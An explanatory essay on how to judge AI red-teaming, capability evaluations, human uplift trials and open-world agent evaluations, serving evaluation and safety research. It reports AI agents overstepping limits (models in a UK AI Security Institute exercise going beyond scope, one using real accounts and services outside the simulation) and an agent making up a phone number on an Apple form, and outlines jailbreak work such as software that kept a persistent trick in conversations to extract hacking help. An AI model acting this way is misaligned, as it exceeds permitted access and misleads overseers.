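# How to judge AI red-teaming and capability evaluations as research methods

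## Red-teaming, capability evaluations and what it means to judge them

Red-teaming and capability evaluation are two ways of testing whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system is dangerous. Red-teaming means trying to make a system behave harmfully or break its rules, to find its weaknesses. A capability evaluation tests what a system can do, regardless of what it tends to do in ordinary use. AI companies, government institutes and outside firms run both kinds of test before a new model is released. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that companies and governments partly rely on such tests when they make decisions about releases. A bad test can therefore lead to a dangerous system being released or a harmless one being held back.

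Red-teaming and capability evaluation differ in the question they test, but people use the term "red-teaming" loosely. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) describes its meaning as still fuzzy, and developers often use it when experts probe a model for dangerous skills, which is capability evaluation under the definitions above.

### One model, two questions

An evaluator may want to know whether a language model can plan a network intrusion, meaning a break-in to an organisation's computers. To find out, the evaluator switches off the safeguards (the refusal rules, filters, monitors and other protections meant to stop harmful use), gives the model a practice network and checks whether its plan works. A different question is whether the safeguards would stop a user from getting that plan. To test this, the safeguards stay on, and testers play a user who keeps trying to get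 the plan after a refusal. The developer hopes for a refusal in this second test, but a refusal spoils the first one because it doesn't show whether the model can plan the intrusion.

The two answers can differ. A weak model with no safeguards will give anyone a plan, but the plan will be useless. A strong model can write a good plan, but good safeguards will keep it from almost everyone. The danger returns if the safeguards fail or someone steals a copy of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up.

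Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports both capability evaluations and red-teaming. (A system card is a developer's account of how it tested a new model.) The two products have identical weights. Fable, the public version, has extra safeguards, and Mythos, for vetted users, relaxes some of them. Anthropic measured hacking skill on Mythos with the safeguards off. In one test, the model received 50 groups of known crashes from the Firefox 147 web browser and had five tries at each to build a working exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to take control of a program. It succeeded in 245 of the 250 tries. To test the safeguards, Anthropic hired outside red teams to attack Fable. One of them, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from Fable alone.

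Both results concern the same weights, and they don't contradict each other. Running the skill test on Fable would have given a badly misleading score. Fable's filters fired throughout the hacking tests, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers most of the requests they flag, so the score would have been roughly the older model's. OpenAI (2026) reports lowering safeguards in some outside tests for the same reason, to measure its models' underlying capability rather than their ordinary behavior in public use.

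### The parts of a test

Every red-teaming exercise or capability evaluation has a target system, a set of tasks or attacks, a harness, a judge, a rule for combining results and a report. Each involves choices that can greatly change the final number.

The target of an evaluation is an exact configuration, which a model's name alone does not identify. When Anthropic sent harmful requests to Fable 5.1 through its programming interface without a system prompt (instructions that the developer places ahead of every conversation), 94.67% of the responses gave no help with the harm. On the company's consumer website, which uses a system prompt, the figure was 99.53%. The failure rates were therefore 5.33% and 0.47%, or about eleven times as high through the programming interface as on the website.

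The evaluator then chooses the tasks or attacks. In a capability evaluation, the tasks represent a skill, and the evaluator decides which ones represent it fairly. Many evaluators use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, run the same way on many systems. In red-teaming, the choice of attacks should follow from a threat model, a statement of who might attack or misuse the system and with what aims, resources and access. Testing against a teenager with an hour to spare calls for different attacks than testing against a state agency with custom software. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) proposes that organisers also settle what they are testing, which weakness they are looking for and what would count as success.

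The harness is the set of prompts, tools, memory, retries and control code through which a model acts during a test. The test also has a budget of time, attempts or tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). On ExploitBench, a benchmark where a model can capture up to 16 flags on the way to a full exploit, Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.80 flags in a single uninterrupted attempt. When the harness prompted it to keep trying each time it stopped early, the average rose to 12.61. A larger budget can improve results far more. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites hacking exercises by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Evaluators call drawing out the best performance or the worst behaviour a system can produce "elicitation", and much of that work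 goes into the harness.

Then a judge (a person, a program or a model) decides whether an output counts as a success or a harm. A program can often judge an exploit, for instance by checking whether the attacker read a secret file. Other cases need a policy. Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and found that all 11 relied on requests its rules permit. In four of those sessions, however, the testers ended up with an exploit after a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps. Whether that makes four breaks or none depends on whether the judge looks at each answer separately or at what the user ends up with. Judges of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, face a similar choice because an agent may finish its task but break a rule along the way. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) objects that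 researchers have treated different judges as interchangeable measures of success.

The rule for combining many verdicts into one figure can reverse a ranking. In another of Anthropic's tests, models looked for flaws in open-source software and tried to exploit them, and received a grade between 0 and 1 on each target. Mythos 5.1 earned the top grade on 17 targets and Claude Opus 5 on only 4. If every grade above zero counts as a success, Opus 5 is very slightly ahead, with 79.4% of trials against 78.7%. The rankings differ because the first measure reflects the ability to build a full attack and the second the ability to find a flaw at all.

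The last step is the report, which OpenAI recommends should state the claim being tested (about capability, safeguards or how systems compare), the system, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks for distorted results. Readers cannot work out any of these from a percentage alone.

### From war games to release decisions

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name "red-teaming" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia's own forces and red for the enemy. By the 1960s the US military was formally using "red team" for the side that modelled Soviet behaviour. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency formed red teams to probe classified computer systems as an intruder would, and commercial security firms took up similar work in the 1990s.

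Developers began red-teaming language models in about 2022. Few AI researchers without a military or security background had heard of the practice when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a large hacker conference, hosted the biggest AI red-teaming exercise held until then. Majumdar and colleagues think red-teaming lost something when it moved to AI, because military red teams questioned whole plans from the start, while AI companies mostly look for flaws in finished models.

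The output of red-teaming has also changed. A security red team traditionally describes the weaknesses it found and how it exploited them, so that they can be repaired. AI red-teaming still produces such descriptions, but it increasingly produces attack success rates, the share of attempted attacks that the judge counts as successful. The testing firm Gray Swan gathers attacks through public competitions and uses them in benchmarks that it runs on each new model. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists, for 54 models, the chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards against helping with chemical weapons. That chance is 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

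Numbers of this kind are easy to tie to a decision. The US government once required developers to share the results of their red-team safety tests, but it later rescinded the order. The companies' own rules have lasted longer. Several companies name in advance the capabilities that would be intolerably risky without safeguards, then test each new model for them, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treated the model as able to help make known biological or chemical weapons but not new ones, and the company released it with the expanded biological safeguards it already used on Fable. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) likewise has separate parts for capabilities and safeguards.

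### Reliability and validity

When a number affects a release decision, the kind of error it may contain matters. Suppose a person who weighs 70 kg steps on a bathroom scale three times, and it shows 73.0, 73.1 and 72.9. The scale has high reliability, the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same answer, but it reads about 3 kg too high every time. A second scale shows 66, 73, 71 and 70. No single reading can be trusted much, but the average is exactly right. Averaging more weighings helps correct the second scale's errors but not the first's. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, makes the same distinction, treating random errors as a problem of reliability and systematic errors as a problem of validity.

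Two forms of validity matter here. One is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. A school mathematics exam made up of long, wordy problems partly measures reading, so a pupil who calculates well but reads slowly gets a mark that is too low, and would get much the same mark on a retake. A capability evaluation in which the model refuses half the tasks has the same fault, because its score mixes willingness with skill. Running it a hundred times makes the score more precise but does not remove the error. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists evidence that can support a claim of construct validity, such as whether the test covers the whole skill or only the part that is easy to measure, and whether scores agree with an outside criterion.

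External validity is the degree to which a test result holds outside the conditions of the test. A pupil who does well in a quiet exam on a known syllabus may struggle with a messy problem at work. In the Firefox test, Anthropic ran the browser's JavaScript engine without the sandbox and other defences that surround it in the real product. The 98% success rate therefore applies only to the engine without those defences, and the rate against a complete browser could be much lower.

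None of this makes the Firefox test a bad one. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) takes from the theory of educational testing the point that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of a score, not to the test itself. The same theory breaks an interpretation into a chain of inferences. For Firefox, the chain runs from what the model did in a run to a score, then to how it would do on similar flaws, then to real attacks on real browsers, and finally to a decision about release. Strong evidence for the early steps does not carry over to the later ones, so a company might be nearly certain of the 98% and still have little idea how many more break-ins a release would cause.

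### Four questions about a method

Judging a testing method means asking whether it fits the purpose, how much its results prove, what resources it requires, and whether its findings are good.

How well a method fits depends on the decision it will inform. A benchmark is useful for ranking twenty models by skill, but much less useful to a company worried about one determined expert with a month to get past one product's filters.

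How much a result proves depends on what else could have produced it. Suppose a test procedure gives a clean result, meaning that no harmful output or dangerous capability was observed, for 95 of every 100 safe systems and 90 of every 100 unsafe ones. A clean result from this procedure is nearly worthless as evidence of safety because the procedure has almost no discrimination, which is how much its results differ between safe and unsafe systems. If only 10 of every 100 unsafe systems came back clean, a clean result would be meaningful evidence of safety. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no risks does not show that the risks are low, especially when red teams have had limited access or resources.

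Evaluations require money and expert hours, and they cause delays. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers can run automated tests fairly quickly but often get only partial insight from them. Expert red-teaming and human uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI help, take longer but give stronger evidence about real risk.

Findings are good if another team could repeat them and somebody can act on them. Red-teaming findings can be hard to repeat because, as Bengio and colleagues report, the team's make-up, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools available can change what it finds.

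A method can do well on one of these questions and badly on another because the features that help with one often hurt elsewhere. Fixed tasks and scoring make a benchmark easy to run and repeat, but they leave no room to investigate a promising weakness. A red team can investigate anything it finds, but two good teams may find different weaknesses, and neither team's findings show how often ordinary users would run into them. One successful attack can prove within a few hours that a weakness exists, and that weakness may be simple to fix, but the attack doesn't show how many others remain. Gray Swan's one-attempt rates allow a comparison across dozens of models, but an attacker who fails once can usually try again.

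Making an evaluation more realistic can also make it harder to contain. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute ran a hacking exercise in simulated networks and gave the models live internet access, so that they would work under conditions closer to a human attacker's. This access also gave the models a way out of the exercise. The institute later identified 19 events in which models had gone beyond its scope. Two of these involved an OpenAI model which, by OpenAI's account, had used real accounts and services outside the simulation. The institute stopped the related evaluations.

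## Choosing a method that fits the question

Few questions need a test as realistic as the UK institute's hacking exercise. How realistic a test must be, and what else it needs, depends on what someone wants to claim from the result.

### Three kinds of claim

OpenAI's guidance for outside evaluators distinguishes three kinds of claim, and each needs a different set-up.

A claim about what a system can do at its best needs strong elicitation, which means using the best harness, tools and budget that a capable user could reasonably bring to the task. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the report should present it as a lower bound on the system's ability.

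A claim that one system is better than another requires testing both under the same conditions. The tasks, scoring and budget stay fixed, and every system runs in one shared harness or in a small set that the evaluator chose in advance. OpenAI's example is the "time horizon" estimated by METR, an independent evaluation organisation. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which METR predicts that an AI agent will succeed with a given reliability. METR uses the same tasks, scoring and small set of harnesses for every model in a batch. After it enlarged the task set and changed its test software, it re-evaluated models under the new set-up. Otherwise, a longer horizon might have come from the new test rather than a better model.

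To support a claim that safeguards are strong enough, testers need to try the best attack that the people in the threat model could mount. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, its experts used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to build software that inserted a reusable trick into the conversation and kept it there from turn to turn. They used this software to get forbidden hacking help across the malicious requests that OpenAI had supplied. If they had typed prompts by hand and failed, they could have claimed only that the safeguards resist simple prompting. Testers can also make an attack too strong by giving themselves far more time or money than any likely attacker has.

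A score can support one of the three claims without supporting the others. In an invented example, an evaluator gives models A and B the same 100 hacking tasks, simple harness and budget, with all safeguards off. Model A solves 60 tasks and model B solves 45. The evaluator can say that A did better than B under these conditions, but not how many tasks A could solve at its best. With a better memory and ten times the budget, A might solve 80. If the developer had promised extra security for any model able to solve 70, the score of 60 would be a poor reason to go without it. The score also doesn't show whether the safeguards work, because they were off.

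The evaluator can't fix this by improving the one test. If the evaluator built a special harness for A and A scored 80, that would be good evidence of A's capability, but comparing it with B's 45 would be unfair because B didn't have the same help. Rerunning the 100 tasks with the safeguards on wouldn't settle the safeguard claim either. If A refused 95 of them, the evaluator would know only how A responds to someone who asks once and gives up. A serious attacker would rephrase the request, split it into innocent-looking parts or write software to do both.

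OpenAI's scheme leaves out claims about what a model tends to do without being asked, such as deceiving its users. The company leaves open how outside evaluators should test for such tendencies.

### Four methods compared

Benchmarks and expert red-teaming are the most familiar methods. Human uplift trials and open-world evaluations are slower and rarer. In an open-world evaluation, researchers give a system a long, realistic task in the real world and then study a few runs closely.

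| Method | Question it can answer | Inference it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Which system does better on these tasks under the same conditions? | A high score means that people could use the system to do harm |
| Expert red-teaming | Can skilled attackers with these resources get harmful output past the safeguards? | The output gives attackers something they could not have got elsewhere |
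| Human uplift trial | How much better do people like these do this task with the model than without it? | Experts, or users of later models, would gain equally little or equally much |
| Open-world evaluation | Can a system do this long, messy task at all, and where does it get stuck? | The system would succeed reliably, or is better than another system |

Benchmarks suit comparisons and can sometimes help rule out a danger. A researcher behind the largest laboratory uplift trial so far, writing for METR (2026), explains that companies used to take some reassurance from models scoring below experts on biology benchmarks. A model that can't answer questions that specialists find manageable probably can't coach a beginner through the work. But a high score doesn't show that a model can give that help. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions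 in their own specialties, and it was still unclear whether a beginner with o3 could do anything new in a laboratory.

Some benchmarks are also becoming less useful for comparing models. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many biology tasks no longer provide useful information about what new models can do. A harder group of tasks still distinguishes between models. Recent gains are concentrated in these harder tasks, which in theory matter more for real-world risk.

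Red-teaming suits questions about safeguards, but it usually stops too early to measure harm. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, point out that an exercise typically ends as soon as harmful content appears, so it doesn't test whether a user could have acted on it. Red-team reports also rarely include a baseline for what the same person could have done with a search engine. For example, a red team might get a model to describe a laboratory procedure that is also in a standard textbook. The safeguard has failed, and the developer may want to repair it, but the failure may have added almost nothing to anyone's ability to do harm.

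*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends asking how much closer a model brings a particular actor to a particular harmful outcome. A state weapons programme already has laboratories, materials and staff, while a lone beginner has none, so the same model may help the two very differently. Measuring that help directly requires testing people as well as the model.

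### Human uplift trials

Vaccaro and colleagues express the result of a human uplift trial as a ratio. If 10 of 100 people complete a task with ordinary tools and 30 of 100 complete it with a model's help, the uplift ratio is 3. They also recommend testing the model alone, because people might only pass on its answers, or might not get the most out of it.

The people working with ordinary tools are the control group. Without them, an evaluator who saw 30 of 100 people succeed with the model could not tell how many would have succeeded anyway. The two groups also need to be alike. If participants could choose their group, the keenest might all pick the model and make it look more useful than it is. Researchers therefore assign people at random, which tends to spread talent, patience and experience evenly between the groups, including differences nobody thought to measure.

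Randomly assigned groups still differ a little by chance, so a trial needs enough people to distinguish a real effect from those differences. Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. A trial with 36% power would miss such an effect about two times in three.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants attempted five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring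 genetic material. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to a group with internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked. The models ran without their safety classifiers, so refusals were less likely to hide what the models could contribute. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The researchers had publicly registered their main outcome before the work began, so they could not quietly swap it for a more striking one afterwards.

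That outcome was completing all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. A confidence interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, so the models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter of what it would otherwise have been, or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

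Other measures tended to favour the group with models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among participants who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. This second comparison is weaker evidence because it drops people after random assignment, and those who stayed may have differed between the groups. When Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps, the group with models was ahead on 21 of them.

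They also pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI help multiplies success on a typical task of this sort by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate is better treated as a hint of modest help than as a finding.

### What a null result rules out

The trial had much less power than its designers intended. They had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the central tasks, and a trial of this size would have had about 90% power to detect a gap that large. But the tasks were far harder than they expected. At the completion rate they actually saw, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%. A doubling of the odds is therefore still quite possible,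 even though the trial found no significant difference.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend planning a trial around the smallest effect that would worry anyone, with at least 95% power to detect it. They suggest an uplift ratio of 5 as an example. They also want researchers to test whether the effect lies within limits set in advance, instead of reporting only that there was no significant difference. The upper end of Hong and colleagues' interval is 2.62, so their study gives good evidence that models from mid-2025 did not make beginners like those in the trial five times as likely to finish.

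How large a trial must be also depends on the size of effect that matters. If the starting success rate is 6.6%, then by a standard approximation about 50 people per group could detect a fivefold increase with 95% power. Detecting a doubling of the odds would take roughly 550 per group, about seven times as many people as Hong and colleagues recruited.

Most earlier trials were far too small for either. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a 2026 paper on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, lists a laboratory trial by Anthropic with 8 participants and another pilot with 10. If the true success rate is 6.6%, a control group of ten has about a 50% chance of having no successes. A small study can't establish that a model gives no help, but it can be useful for learning what goes wrong. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from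 AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), for example, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory recorded how beginners dealt with the AI system, the equipment and one another, as well as whether they succeeded.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) draws a conclusion that its method cannot support. Reflection, an AI developer, ran a small trial to see whether its Beam model helped beginners plan a biological weapon more than Kimi K3, a competing model, did. The company acknowledges that the result was not statistically significant and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. It nevertheless cites the small sample and a large outlier as grounds for concluding that neither model offers "material bio uplift", when both are reasons to conclude less. Showing that neither model helps would also require a comparison with people who had no model, and enough participants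 to rule out an effect that would matter.

### From one task and one year to another

Uplift can differ greatly between planning something and doing it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), beginners worked on eight sets of biology problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). CSIS describes a similar study in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, but it stresses that the participants wrote protocols and did not produce anything.

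These results are compatible with the laboratory trial, because a person may write a much better plan with a model's help and still fail in the lab for lack of hands-on practice. In Zhang's study, the models working alone often did better than the beginners they were helping, so the beginners were not getting the full benefit of the models. Hong and colleagues saw signs of the same problem, as 40% of the people with access to models never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped with troubleshooting.

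The models have also improved since the summer of 2025. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks to see where they had gone wrong. In the DNA task, the original records suggested that 56 people in the model group had requested the right materials, but the notebooks showed that only 29 of them had used a combination of materials and method that could have worked. Many of the others had failed at a planning step that needed no laboratory skill, often after bad advice from a model. A lack of hands-on skill had looked like the main obstacle because only 12 of the 56 succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants.

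If 12 of the 29 people with a workable plan succeeded, the success rate for the hands-on part was about 41%, not the 21% that the original records implied. The rate for an average beginner may be lower, because people who planned well were probably more capable or more careful than the rest. Still, the reanalysis weakens the main reason for expecting the null result to last. A better chatbot might have changed little if the obstacle had been manual skill, but better models can fix bad advice, and by this account they have partly done so. Nobody can tell from the transcripts how many more beginners would finish with a 2026 model, so finding out would take another trial.

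The 2025 trial does provide a baseline for that new trial. Experts had disagreed about how many beginners could do this work unaided, and forecasters had put the figure at 12%, nearly twice what Hong and colleagues found. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk moved into a notably narrower range after forecasters saw the results and one another's estimates. METR's author suggests that if a later trial found uplift of, say, 15 percentage points, the policy implications would now be much clearer.

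### Should uplift trials be routine?

Vaccaro and colleagues think it is worth running trials that compare what people can do with and without the model. Developers already promise to watch for "meaningful" or "significant" help to people who want to do harm, and nobody can check such a promise without that comparison. METR's author proposes running trials about every six months, separately from any particular release.

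The separation is meant to answer the objection about delay. Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, while four new leading models came out during Hong and colleagues' trial. Under the proposal, companies would keep using quick benchmarks for each release, and periodic trials would check whether the benchmarks were still a good guide to real uplift. If a trial found a worrying level of uplift, the developer would tighten the safeguards on a model already in use. This works only if the developer still controls the model. It can't recall a model's weights after publishing them, so for open-weight models the evidence is needed before release.

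Vaccaro and colleagues suggest filling the gaps between trials with a formula that predicts uplift from benchmark scores. Researchers would fit it using models for which they have both, and would run new trials only as spot checks or when a model's predicted uplift crosses a set limit. But each trial yields only a few data points. At two trials a year, it would take years to properly fit a formula with even five benchmarks, and by then some of those benchmarks would probably be too easy to be useful.

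Cost is a weaker objection to running a trial than it first appears. Hong and colleagues' trial cost $1.9 million, which METR's author compares with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks. Staff were scarcer than money, and four people worked on the trial for more than a year. Once the laboratory and recruits are in place, letting participants use an additional model adds little cost. But if participants can switch freely between models, as they could in 2025, the trial measures the models' combined effect and can't isolate the effect of the one a company is about to release.

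Researchers also have to decide whom to test. Hong and colleagues studied beginners, but a team of trained biologists might gain more from a model, or gain something more dangerous. METR's author expects trials with experts to be much harder to run. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, and success at inventing something new is harder to score than success at a known procedure.

### Open-world evaluations

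Open-world evaluations take a different approach to realism by giving an AI agent the whole task. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, use the term for evaluations on long, messy tasks, usually in real settings, where people may clear incidental obstacles and evaluators read the agent's logs instead of relying on a score. They argue that a task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough for developers to train on, so models can do well on the benchmark without gaining the broader ability. Benchmarks can also make agents look less capable than they are. For example, an agent may fail because a website requires proof that it is human, even though it could have done the rest of the task.

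In the first experiment of a project called CRUX, researchers asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They were less interested in the programming than in the other steps: certificates, a public privacy policy, compliance forms and Apple's review. They gave the agent a computer, the accounts it needed and the option of asking for help. They also told it that they were evaluating it and would count avoidable requests. Two earlier practice runs, neither of which reached Apple, had exposed faults in the set-up.

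The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later. People had to intervene five times, but the researchers attributed four of these interventions to Apple's rules or to a software crash. The fifth was avoidable, because the agent had lost track of login details it had already received. The logs also showed that the agent had made up a phone number for Apple's form, an error that didn't stop the run. Apple approved the app despite the made-up number and a sound switch that did nothing.

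The run cost about $1,000, nearly all of it for checking whether Apple had replied. Building and submitting the app cost $25, which is the figure that would matter to a spammer who wanted to submit thousands of apps. The researchers warned Apple four weeks before they published. A single success was enough to show that app stores might soon have a problem, without measuring how reliably the agent would succeed.

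A failure is harder to interpret, as a later experiment by an overlapping team shows. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two AI papers and set an agent to answer each from scratch. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the findings. Each agent had $3,000 to spend on Claude Opus 4.8, extra computing power for experiments, and six days to work, including a one-day extension. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

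One paper received a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents handled the engineering well. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. Their starting ideas resembled the human researchers' early ones, but the agents dropped these ideas after small, weak tests and then spent days defending a narrow negative result. The AI reviewers they consulted raised many of the same objections as the human experts did later, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

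Two failed runs are weak evidence of an agent's success rate. An agent that could write an acceptable paper one time in five would still fail twice in a row 64% of the time. The logs are better evidence than the count, because they show that the same habits ruined both papers. Those habits appeared again when the team repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness, so bad luck or a fault in one harness is a less likely explanation. These results don't show whether newer models would fail in the same way. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because the company had deliberately limited that model's abilities in AI research.

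The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the core researchers were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and the paper acknowledges that this could have affected how they designed the study and interpreted the logs. To limit this risk, the researchers collected predictions from twelve collaborators before sharing any results. The median forecast was a 30% chance that the agents would produce a paper worth at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about the engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

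### Can anyone repeat or compare them?

This kind of work can look unscientific because a few runs interpreted by hand give no error bars, and another team can't reproduce them exactly. Apple's reviewers may behave differently next month, and an agent that repeats the task next year may find the earlier solution online. Where people helped, readers also have to trust the researchers' account of which help mattered. For instance, the researchers had to use their judgment to classify the software crash in the app experiment as an infrastructure fault.

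Kapoor and colleagues accept most of this, and agree that such evaluations can't cleanly rank models, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than two agents do. But they argue that standard conditions are part of what makes benchmarks unrealistic, so an evaluator who wants to know what happens outside those conditions has to give some of them up. They also distinguish repeating a run from checking its analysis. Other researchers can use the published logs to check the paper's interpretation of what the agent did, even though nobody can recreate the ten days it spent waiting for Apple.

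One well-documented success is enough to show that an agent did something, but documented cases are less convincing as evidence of why an agent failed. In the research experiment, the collaborators read the same events and could not agree whether the agents had lacked creativity, judgment or the ability to let go of an early conclusion. Outsiders can't examine all of the evidence, because one of the two papers was still unpublished and the team withheld the detailed logs of that paper's agent.

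When an evaluator doesn't state the claim being tested, critics and enthusiasts can also end up arguing about different claims. In another project, an Anthropic researcher had Claude agents build a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form a computer can run, for about $20,000. Admirers saw months of expert work done in days, while critics saw a product well below professional standards. Kapoor and colleagues think both had a point. The project gave strong evidence that agents can work productively for a long time on a well-specified task, but much weaker evidence that the result was fit to use.

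## Whether a test measures the capability it names

Admirers and critics of the compiler could examine the program itself. With a benchmark, most people see only a name and a score, and they assume the name describes what the score means. If a model gets 80% on a "reasoning test", they conclude that it can reason.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) compares benchmarks to psychological tests and writes the step from measurement to inference as M ∧ A → I. A measurement M supports an inference I only together with assumptions A, which people rarely state.

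### From a score to a capability

Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly. To conclude that it can reason, someone has to accept roughly these premises:

1. The scoring is right, so the 160 answers marked correct really are correct and the other 40 are wrong.
2. The 200 questions are a fair sample from a larger pool, the model didn't see them in training, and there are enough of them to estimate how it would do on the whole pool.
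3. A model that does well on this pool also does well on other kinds of reasoning problem.
4. Doing well on all those problems is what people mean by "reasoning".
5. Getting 80% of them right is enough to count as being able to do it.

Statistics mainly helps estimate a model's score on a whole pool of questions from its score on a sample. If a model gets 80% on 200 randomly chosen questions, its true score on the pool is probably between about 74% and 86%. Two thousand questions would narrow that range, but if they were all number sequences, they still wouldn't show that the model can plan a journey or follow a legal argument.

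Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend stating the intended conclusion, listing the conditions it depends on, gathering evidence for and against each condition, and narrowing the conclusion to fit the evidence. For a test of number-sequence puzzles, the narrowed conclusion might be that the model "solves about 80% of new number-sequence puzzles when asked once". This is a much smaller claim than "can reason", but the test supports it.

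A test can leave out part of the capability it names, which psychologists call construct underrepresentation. The Firefox test has this problem when used to measure hacking skill. It started from known crashes, so a model could do very well on it and still be poor at finding flaws.

A score can depend on something other than the capability the test names. Suppose model A solves 90 of 100 problems but breaks the required answer format a fifth of the time, while model B solves 80 and always follows the format. If misformatted answers are marked wrong, A scores about 72 and B scores 80, so the worse problem-solver gets the higher score. Attack success rates have a similar weakness when a judge counts harmless text as harmful.

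### How benchmarks fall short

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how well benchmark designers deal with these problems. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, then screened out papers that didn't fit, and 29 experts reviewed the remaining 522 and kept 445. For each benchmark, a reviewer recorded what its designers wanted to measure, the tasks and scoring they chose, and their evidence that the benchmark worked.

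Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what their benchmarks were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, so only about four in ten benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. "Harmlessness" is one of the contested terms, which matters for anyone using a benchmark to judge safety.

The choice of tasks was often weak too. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to get. Such data can leave out the hard part of a skill. For example, mathematics contests that ban calculators use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a good score on their questions doesn't show that a model can handle awkward numbers.

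Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just over half (53.4%) gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. A benchmark without such evidence may still be good, but its users have to trust that it is.

These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at a conference, so it provides little evidence about the tests developers build for their own release decisions.

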